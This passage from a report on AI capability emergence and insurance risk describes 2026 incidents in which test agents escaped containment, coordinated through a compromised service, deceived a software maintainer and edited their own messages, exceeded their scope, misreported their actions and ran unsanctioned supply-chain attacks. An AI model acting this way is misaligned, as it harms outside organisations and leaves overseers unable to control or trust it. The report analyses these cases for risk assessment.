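Exact match might have created the clusters by turning small differences between runs into large ones. To check this, the researchers took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the answers, and the clusters remained. They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over a long answer would hide them. This measure is demanding, but it has no cutoff that could separate two nearly alike runs.

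### The same test on a language model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training on different mixes of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random values for each mix.

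The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, behaved much like the toy models:

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most runs scored close to zero.
- With 10%, the runs split. One cluster stayed near zero and the other scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better.

When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had no failing cluster. Its runs also formed clusters at lower shares, although the paper's appendix gives 20 runs per mix for those tests. The larger model thus needed less material to learn the task reliably, but its result still depended on the seed over a range of mixes.

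Guessing on MMLU earns 25%, so a model near zero must be failing to give a valid answer at all. The two clusters mostly separate models that have relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from models that haven't. Zhao and colleagues make the same point, and add that some of the successful runs had also recovered a little knowledge. The clusters appear in the loss on the answers as well, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of general training loss across the same runs had a single smooth peak, so that loss alone would not have revealed the clusters.

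A third experiment tested models on English grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving "does", the main auxiliary verb. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, would wrongly move "doesn't". The training questions were consistent with both rules. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Six-layer models scored higher on average but varied more, with most scoring 100% and some scoring zero.

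### Neither a fixed threshold nor an artifact

Zhao and colleagues disagree with both sides of the earlier debate. Wei and colleagues treated an ability as something that appears at a particular scale. The seed experiments do show a minimum scale, but it may be far below the scale at which anyone notices the ability, and above that minimum, whether a model gains the ability depends largely on chance. Schaeffer and colleagues held that many jumps come from the metric. In these experiments, an individual model either has learned the procedure or hasn't, and a continuous metric shows the difference. The probability that training produces a model that has learned the procedure changes smoothly with scale.

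If that is right, forecasters, including insurers pricing coverage for the next model, need to estimate both the chance that the next run succeeds and how well the model will perform if it does. Extending a curve through one run per model size does not separate the two.

There is little evidence that frontier models behave this way. The counting and addition models have at most a dozen layers and learn a single task. The Qwen experiment randomised only the top of a model whose other layers had already learned to handle exam questions, so it measured the role of luck in relearning rather than in learning from scratch. The researchers also chose a training mix in which MMLU questions had to compete with news text, because they expected that mix to produce clusters.

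A direct test at the frontier would be too expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million, so a test with 80 runs would cost about $40 billion.

Luck may matter less at the frontier, because large models land in the successful cluster more often and a developer who finds an ability missing can add training data for it. But the Qwen results suggest that greater size moves the uncertain range towards rarer material without removing it. Developers also add data only for abilities they test for. A harmful ability that nobody tests for could be present in one training run and absent from the next, and the training loss would look the same. This is an extrapolation from small models, but none of the frontier evidence rules it out.

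### A steady index and leaping benchmarks

Measurements of frontier models look smooth or abrupt depending on how many results they combine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year.

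Scores on single benchmarks can rise much faster than composite scores. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best score at release was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's later test reports give 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index would have risen by 6 or 7 points between March and September. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor on another composite scale, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026).

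The two patterns are compatible. The log-odds of the three ARC-AGI-3 scores are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. Counting from the benchmark's release, they rose by roughly one a month both before and after July. If each point on a composite index adds one to the log-odds on some benchmark, six points of steady progress take the score from 0.5% to 67%. The leap would then be the steep rise in the middle of any S-shaped curve. Three scores from two developers can't establish that this happened, but the July result does show that a model with an intermediate score existed.

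A composite index is poorly suited to detecting jumps. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a gain of 62 points on one benchmark raises the result by only about 1.6 points. Epoch's index is not a plain average, but it still measures general progress and can hide an abrupt change in one ability. A sudden gain of two or three points on the index would also be hard to distinguish from noise. The 90% interval for o1-mini, the first model in the series, runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the current rate.

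The index does show changes in pace. *Reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year. Models without this feature have gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Over two years the two rates differ by 16 points, so an analyst who had assumed the slower rate would have made a large error even though no jump occurred. Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the scale. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it uses the logarithm of the length of task that agents can complete, because steady doubling forms a straight line on that scale but curves sharply upward when plotted in minutes or hours.

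Pooling many models can hide jumps, just as pooling benchmarks can. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But they fitted smooth curves to the data, which can't contain a jump. The combined curve would also look gradual if each family of models had a threshold at a different size. Their result is good evidence that abilities don't switch on at the same size in all models, but only weak evidence about whether they switch on suddenly within a single family.

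A single benchmark can reveal an abrupt change, but its score depends on more than the model. The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different developers, and the higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Comparing 0.5% in March with 99.9% in September would credit the model with about 37 percentage points that depended on the harness.

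Those 37 points are still real for anyone exposed to an agent's mistakes. Customers use a model with a harness, so a harness update can change an agent's abilities overnight, without a new model or any change in training loss.

### The disagreement in the 2026 safety report

Bengio and colleagues write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Their example is the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually with scale. This example doesn't closely fit the definition by Wei and colleagues, because the change was in the prompt. Like the harness result, it shows that a test can miss an ability the model already has.

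The safety report does not choose between the competing explanations. It notes that researchers disagree about how predictable such leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make them easier to forecast. The remaining dispute is therefore more about forecasting than about the shape of curves, and predictability may differ from case to case. If the metric causes the jump, a finer metric may give warning of it. If the jump occurs at a loss threshold, scores from models whose loss is still above the threshold give no warning, and a forecaster needs some other sign, such as performance with hints. If training outcomes are random, even a perfect understanding of the average outcome leaves the next model's outcome uncertain.

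Some researchers think score curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue, and Berti and colleagues agree, that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of its workings predicts its behaviour. Testing for this means finding the mechanism inside the model, changing it, and checking whether the ability changes too. Researchers have begun to do this for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested.

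## What each account implies for completed harmful actions

Insurers pay for harm, and how AI ability grows is not a reliable guide to how harm will grow. Harm could jump even if ability grows smoothly and the sudden rises in benchmark scores are metric artifacts, and it could grow smoothly even if ability jumps.

### Harms that add up and harms that need every step

*Additive harm* grows with each error. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average cost of $40. It loses its owner $8,000 a day. In general,

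expected loss = n × (1 − p) × c

where n is the number of decisions, p is the chance of getting each one right and c is the cost of an error. This has the same form as the token edit distance that Schaeffer and colleagues used, and it changes just as smoothly. If the next model generation halves the error rate, the expected loss halves. For wrong refunds, or for records that an agent exposes one at a time, the smooth account carries over from ability to harm.

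For a given error rate, the expected loss is the same even when errors cluster, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its parts are related. Clustering affects only the spread of losses. For example, two agents can both lose an average of $4,000 a day on refunds. One gets 1% of refunds wrong every day and loses $4,000 each day. The other misreads the refund policy on one day in a hundred, gets every refund wrong that day, and loses $400,000, but loses nothing on the other 99 days.

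*All-or-nothing harm* occurs only if every step of a sequence succeeds. An agent that reaches a company's payment system but fails at the approval step steals nothing. Exact-match scoring is just as strict, but researchers can replace it with a metric that gives partial credit. Changing the metric would not change whether the transfer goes through. For harms like this, smooth improvement in ability can still produce a steep rise in harm.

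The two kinds of harm can also move in opposite directions as agents improve. Better agents make fewer mistakes with refunds, so harm from those mistakes falls. But they also complete more of the steps in a harmful sequence, so harm that occurs only when every step is completed can rise at the same time.

### The arithmetic of 32 steps

Take an attack with 32 steps. Assume that the agent has the same chance p of success at each step, that the steps are independent, and that the first failure ends the attempt. Then

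chance of completing the attack = p^32

average number of steps completed = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.88 | 7.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.92 | 10.7 | 6.9% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |

Suppose that each completed step exposes 1,000 records and that the last step also gives the agent control of the whole network. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of records exposed rises less than fourfold, from 4,000 to 15,300, while the chance of the agent taking over the network rises about 245-fold.

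In principle, a forecaster who knew that the next model would reach 0.95 could predict the 19% in advance. In practice, the exponent magnifies any error in p. Raising p by 1% of its value raises the chance of completion by more than a third. A forecaster who estimates p at 0.90, give or take 0.02, can only put the attack's chance of success between 1.7% and 6.9%.

Even for an existing model, measuring p that precisely (with 95% confidence) takes about 860 attempts at single steps, or about 90 runs if each ends at the first failure. Forecasting p for a model that hasn't been trained yet adds more error. An error of 2 percentage points, the average for Krajewski and colleagues' scaling law, is enough to produce the fourfold range above.

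### Where the steps are not independent

There is some evidence that long tasks behave roughly like chains of independent steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined software task results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

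A constant failure rate does not fit the data exactly. If the rate were constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Agents start failing on shorter tasks than a constant rate predicts, and their success rate then falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

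Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show this, because the average over all tasks can have exactly the same shape if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Running the same task repeatedly gives more information. In METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent.

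Ruiqi Zhao found no evidence of a declining failure rate after accounting for repeated runs. In METR's earlier dataset, the results for all five frontier models suggested that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes made later steps harder. In the later dataset, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times. The analysis also rests on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, so it remains unclear whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task.

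The 32-step results can change greatly if the steps aren't independent. The most important departure from independence is probably recovery. If an agent notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, a step with p = 0.80 succeeds 96% of the time, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.08% to 27%. Kwa, West and colleagues observed that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes. A forecaster who tracked only first-attempt success rates would miss most of this effect. However, a security team that reacts to the first failed attempt prevents the retry.

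Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If an agent's chance of success at each step is 0.85 on half of all networks and 0.95 on the other half, the average is still 0.90, but the average chance of completing an attack is 10% instead of 3.4%. Nearly all the completed attacks are on the more vulnerable networks.

A single hard step can matter more than all the others. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of the steps but only 5% of the time at the remaining one. Its chance of completing the attack is 3.7%, about the same as if it succeeded 90% of the time at every step. If the next model succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time, the chance rises to 66%. In this case, the harm follows the same pattern as the ability to do the hard step. If that ability appears only below some training loss, or only in some training runs, so does most of the harm.

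### Simulated attacks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and that no model had completed the attack before Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, averaged 22 steps, 38% more than Opus 4.6, and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

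Under the simple model, an average of 22 steps out of 32 corresponds to a 97.6% chance of success per step and a 46% chance of completing the attack, while an average of 16 corresponds to 95.3% and 22%. The chance per step is much higher than the 69% you get by dividing 22 by 32. An agent with a 69% chance per step would complete the attack about six times in a million. Both AI models completed fewer attacks than the simple model predicts. With ten runs each, this could be bad luck, but it would also happen if the later steps were harder than the early ones.

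AISI's agents also kept trying after a failure, up to a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. How often an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on how much the attacker is willing to spend.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two equally able models could easily differ by that much over ten attempts. Three completions in ten is consistent with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%. The corresponding range for the success rate per step is only 92% to 99%, so a tester can know that rate quite well and still know little about how often the whole attack will succeed.

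The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. A single hard stretch seems to have blocked all the later steps. The change is also a problem for an insurer who sorts claims by model generation, because it happened between two versions of the same model.

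In December, AISI published results from a harder test called Zero Energy, in which it had not planted a route to the target as it had in earlier tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

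*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Engadget) reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

The test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, which in effect shortened the attack chain. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences but no security team, so the result provides little evidence about how the models would perform against a network that people monitor. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same setup, these conditions don't explain why it failed.

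Whether these results amount to a jump is disputed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued before the December result that the cyber abilities of frontier models follow a longstanding trend and are not an unexpected leap. AISI's estimates of that trend kept changing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026.

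A steady trend in task length can produce a steep rise in completed attacks. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 2.5-hour task has a 0.4% chance of completing a 20-hour one. After the 2.5-hour figure doubles twice, which takes about nine months at AISI's February rate, the chance on the 20-hour task is 25%. So even if the Forum is right about the trend, a company that last checked its defences nine months earlier would face an attacker much more likely to complete a long attack.

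### From a jump in ability to a jump in harm

A jump in ability implies a jump in harm only if several further premises hold. One is that the agent can already do everything else the harm requires reliably. Suppose a new model goes from never managing one step of the 32-step attack to always managing it, but succeeds only 80% of the time at each of the other steps. Its chance of completing the attack rises from zero to only 0.1%, so expected losses would barely increase, even though its ability at that one step improved as much as possible.

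Another premise is that an attacker has access to a model without safeguards and to the target network. AISI tests models with their safeguards off, while the public versions have protections against use in cyberattacks. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and "avoid or outpace any detection or security team". Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations not to take the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

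Haigh expects similar abilities to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that such models lag the frontier by four to six months. If he is right, access will widen after the jump in ability, at a date that is easier to foresee than the jump itself. Harm could then rise sharply at a time when the best models had not changed.

The agent or its user must also use the ability harmfully. In September 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other organisations rely on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the tests ran entirely in a simulation, with the safeguards against such activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and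 GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These figures measure how often a fixed outcome occurs, not how severe it is. Based on them, an insurer could expect this kind of failure 4.6 times as often, but would have no reason to expect each one to cost more. The average cost over all failures would still rise, because an expensive kind of failure would make up a larger share of them.

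The zero for GPT-5.5 also doesn't establish that its true rate is zero. The other two percentages match 14 and 3 out of 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently once it notices that it is in a simulation.

OpenAI's test of the same two models gave the opposite ranking. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI designed the test after the July attack on Hugging Face to see whether a model would overstep its limits when a task was difficult or impossible. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data.

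A developer's report on its own product deserves some caution, but both sets of results can be true. A model can behave better in most situations and worse in one, like the third generation in the last row of the invented claims table.

Greater ability can also prevent harm. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, which a faulty test setup had left within reach. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the oldest model identified the systems as real and carried on, while the newest, a research prototype, identified its target as real and stopped. The newest model's ability to tell a real company from a test limited the damage, although Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have.

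### Failures that need a new ability

Any agent can issue a wrong refund, but to conceal something deliberately, a model has to work out what its supervisor can see and then give a false account that will survive a check. A model without that ability can't fail in this way, however often people use it. Its insurance claims would show no concealment, but neither would those of a model that managed it once in ten million tasks. An insurer can't tell from the claims record which kind of model it is covering, so it is no better off if the ability grew smoothly from some tiny rate.

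Most of the evidence comes from 2026 tests of hacking ability. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that it pursued its goal by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done. This is weak evidence of concealment, since a model can misreport its actions without intending to hide anything.

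An incident later that month is stronger evidence. AISI ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models that had access to the live internet. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, and altered its own earlier messages after someone called out the activity.

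Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. AISI said that deception arising as a by-product of pursuing a task had been "largely theoretical" until recently. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, which matters because deceiving characters in an exercise is not the same as deceiving a supervisor. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off, so the rate of 10 in 122 does not apply to ordinary use.

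A human reviewer rejected the code, so the attempt failed near its end. Because the harm was all-or-nothing, the failed attempt caused no large loss and would barely appear in a claims record. Only one person's decision prevented a serious outcome, so near misses are more informative than claims for this kind of failure. Insurers will learn about near misses only if developers and customers report them.

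AISI modelled its September test on incidents like this one, and concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test for. But it called finding failures that no earlier model has had "an urgent and open technical question", Help Net Security reports. OpenAI also sees a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading models' written reasoning.

Concealment would also distort the records of every other kind of failure. If an agent hid half of its mistakes, its insurer would at first receive half as many claims and could easily mistake that for an improvement. Some of the hidden mistakes would surface later, when they might have done more harm.

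## What sets the size of a loss once a failure occurs

The cost of a failure depends on the agent's ability, but also on what its owner allows it to do, how soon somebody notices, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how many copies of the agent are making the same mistake. For an agent that repeats a costly mistake until someone stops it, a rough formula is

loss = n × r × t × c × (1 − u)

where n is the number of firms using the agent, r is the number of costly mistakes per firm per day, t is the number of days until somebody stops it, c is the average cost of a mistake, and u is the share of the money that the firms recover. Ability mostly affects r, and it can lengthen t if the agent conceals its mistakes. Permissions and spending authority mostly determine c.

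### One fault in four deployments

Suppose a customer-service agent has a fault that makes it accept forged documents. Fraudsters find out and send ten forgeries a day to every firm that uses the agent, and nobody notices for three days. Some firms let the agent issue refunds of up to $500, so the fraudsters send them $500 refund claims. Others let it pay suppliers, so the fraudsters send them $20,000 invoices.

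| Deployment | Forgeries accepted | Cost of each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, $500 refund limit | 30 | $500 | $15,000 |
| One firm, payment authority | 30 | $20,000 | $600,000 |
| 1,000 firms, $500 refund limit | 30,000 | $500 | $15 million |
| 1,000 firms, payment authority | 30,000 | $20,000 | $600 million |

The agent has the same abilities and the same fault in every row, but the last loss is 40,000 times the first.

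Detection and recovery can matter almost as much. If the single firm with payment authority noticed after three hours, it would lose about $25,000 instead of $600,000. If it noticed after three days but its bank recovered 60% of the money, it would lose $240,000. Almost none of the harm from a leak of customer records can be undone, because nobody can recall a copy.

In the thousand-firm rows, the severity of the loss to an insurer depends on how many of the firms it covers. Each firm with payment authority still loses $600,000, which is an ordinary claim for an insurer that covers only one of them, but an insurer that covers them all has a $600 million loss from a single cause. Some contracts have an aggregation clause, which treats claims with a common cause as one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies could specify what counts as a common cause.

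### Steps that people decide

A firm moves from the first row of the table to the second when someone connects the agent to the payment system. The expected loss from a failure then jumps, in the strict sense, although the model's training loss and benchmark scores don't change.

The number of firms exposed to a fault can also jump, because a provider can replace the model behind thousands of firms' agents on the same day, whereas human employees don't all change their habits at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, a change that had little to do with ability, then reversed it a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. Trout and colleagues cite this as a deliberate change that reached every customer and turned out to be undesirable. Retiring a popular model can have a similar effect, since all the firms that relied on it have to switch at about the same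 time.

These jumps are easier to foresee than jumps in ability because somebody chooses when they happen. For example, an insurer can require policyholders to report new permissions. It may have more trouble learning about a model update, because the provider schedules it and the policyholder may not hear of it in advance.

### What a firm limit does

A firm limit can keep losses the same even when ability jumps. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, models software subscriptions that cap how much a customer can use. His formula for the provider's cost also fits an agent with a spending cap:

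C = min(K, S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N)

N is the number of costly events in a period, each S is the cost of one event, and K is the cap on the total. Suppose the agent in the first row can refund at most $5,000 a day. Ten forgeries a day cost exactly that much. If a faster model processes 100 forgeries a day, the daily loss would be $50,000 without the cap but is still $5,000 with it.

The $500 limit on each refund caps the loss from one mistake but not the total loss, because the faster model can make more mistakes. A spending cap also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. An agent that can't refund more than $500 may still be able to send the customer database to a stranger.

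The payout limit in an insurance policy follows the same formula, but it protects only the insurer. The policyholder, or whoever the agent harmed, bears any loss above the limit.

### The test agents that reached real organisations

In July 2026, two developers disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. These incidents give some idea of how much ability and failed containment each contribute to a loss. Both developers had been testing models without the full safeguards of their public products.

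OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to have no internet access during testing. They reached it by combining previously unknown flaws in a service on OpenAI's network, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test answers.

This took considerable ability, some of which came from the agents working together. They used the compromised service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. OpenAI thinks this may have let them achieve much more than any one agent could have. Running many copies at once can therefore do more than multiply a loss by the number of copies, because copies that cooperate can cause failures that a single copy could not.

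Containment also failed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant what the team had seen was. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning during these tests, and it says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

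Both claims come from the developer and benefit from hindsight. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easier test than catching it the first time. The 100-fold difference is in frequency, not severity.

The models in Anthropic's cases needed less ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the faulty test setup left a path to the internet open, and the models needed only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The instructions said there was no internet access, so the models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The break-ins happened in six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, about 1 in 23,500.

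Failed containment seems to explain most of what happened in Anthropic's tests, since a much weaker model can try a weak password. In OpenAI's case, the model's capability and failed containment were probably both necessary, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the outcome each one explains. A less able model would probably not have found a way out, and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products might well have stopped the same model.

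The documented harm was modest:

- Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that its users download.
- Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that OpenAI's models also broke into four accounts on four outside services.
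- In the most serious of the three cases, Anthropic says, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

None of the three companies gives a figure for the loss in its account. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned run, at what it calls "significant cost". As the developer, OpenAI may well have lost more than the victims.

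The damage at Hugging Face was limited by what the agents did with their access, not by their ability or by containment. They had gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers, but they were looking for test answers. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The same break-in could have led to a far larger loss without any increase in ability. If the agents had altered a popular public model, for example, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

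Detection times also varied widely. The public registry's security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed them until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had detected anything. An intruder that wanted to do more damage would have had about three months to do it.

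### One model behind many firms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. This figure is uncertain because they also describe it as a share of the market, and they list the share of deployed agents that depend on these providers as something nobody systematically tracks.

They see two reasons why a failure at one provider might not affect all its customers. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. A backup helps in an outage, which everyone notices at once. It helps less with a fault like the one involving forged documents, because nobody knows to switch for three days.

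*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six standard criteria to test whether insurers could cover a failure of a widely shared model. Such a failure meets two, because it happens at random and policyholders have no control over it. It partly meets a third, which requires that insurers can assess its probability and size, because providers publish reports on past incidents but there are few to learn from. It fails the other three, which require losses to be independent of each other, the largest possible loss to have a bound, and the premium to be affordable.

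To see why independence matters, suppose each of the thousand firms with payment authority has a 1% chance per year of suffering the forged-documents fault. The insurer's expected loss is $6 million a year whether or not the firms share a model. If the faults are independent, about ten firms are affected in a typical year, and the total loss exceeds $11 million less than once in a hundred years. If all the firms use the same model and the fault affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $600 million about once a century.

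The insurer then needs $600 million in reserve instead of $11 million. The average loss per firm is $6,000 in both cases, but if each dollar of reserve costs the insurer 8 cents a year, the premium per firm rises from about $6,900 to $54,000, which few firms would pay.

An insurer can never owe more than the sum of its policy limits, although Leung and colleagues treat the loss as unbounded because the number of exposed firms is large and growing. Gomes makes the same point about usage caps and calls the sum a loose bound, since customers who behave independently rarely all reach their caps in the same period. But policyholders that share a model might all reach their limits together if it fails, so the insurer may have to plan for close to the full sum.

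Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers the combined losses of many policyholders from such a failure. They worked from public materials, not signed contracts, and had no claims data, so their analysis can't be used to estimate how large the losses would be, though it does explain why insurers avoid this risk.

One proposed solution is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a defined event occurs, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. Nobody has agreed on which event should trigger such a bond for AI. A provider might withdraw a model without causing much insured loss, or a fault might cause customers large losses without any outage. Leung and colleagues expect simpler measures to come first, such as providers accepting some liability in their contracts and customers spreading their work over several providers.

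### Whether limits hold as models improve

Firms tend to relax limits as agents improve. Suppose a manager accepts an expected loss of 50 cents per decision. If the agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the manager can let it spend $500 at a time. If a newer agent makes a mistake once in 100,000 decisions, the same rule allows $50,000. The expected loss hasn't changed, but a single failure can now cost 100 times as much because the manager has given the more capable agent more authority. Trout and colleagues observe that firms are increasingly letting agents move money and authorise transactions.

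More capable agents may also get round limits. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the service that its agents had exploited, and the agents regained internet access the same day. Approval steps can also fail. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some limits fail without the model trying to get round them. Gomes cites a subscriber whose software bypassed a usage cap because of a configuration error and ran up about $1,800 in charges in two days.

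One argument for limits is that someone has to decide to raise them, and an insurer can ask about that decision and charge for it. A limit can also be outside the agent's control. For example, a bank can refuse any transfer above a set amount, whatever instructions the agent sends. By contrast, the service that OpenAI's agents exploited was available to them inside the test environment.

This addresses the worry about growing authority better than the worry about circumvention. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems even though those were also outside the test environment and belonged to another company. A bank's defences may be much better, but they are also software, so agents might get past them too.

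So a limit is best treated as something that holds with some probability. If q is the chance that an agent gets round it, then

expected loss per failure = (1 − q) × loss within the limit + q × loss beyond it

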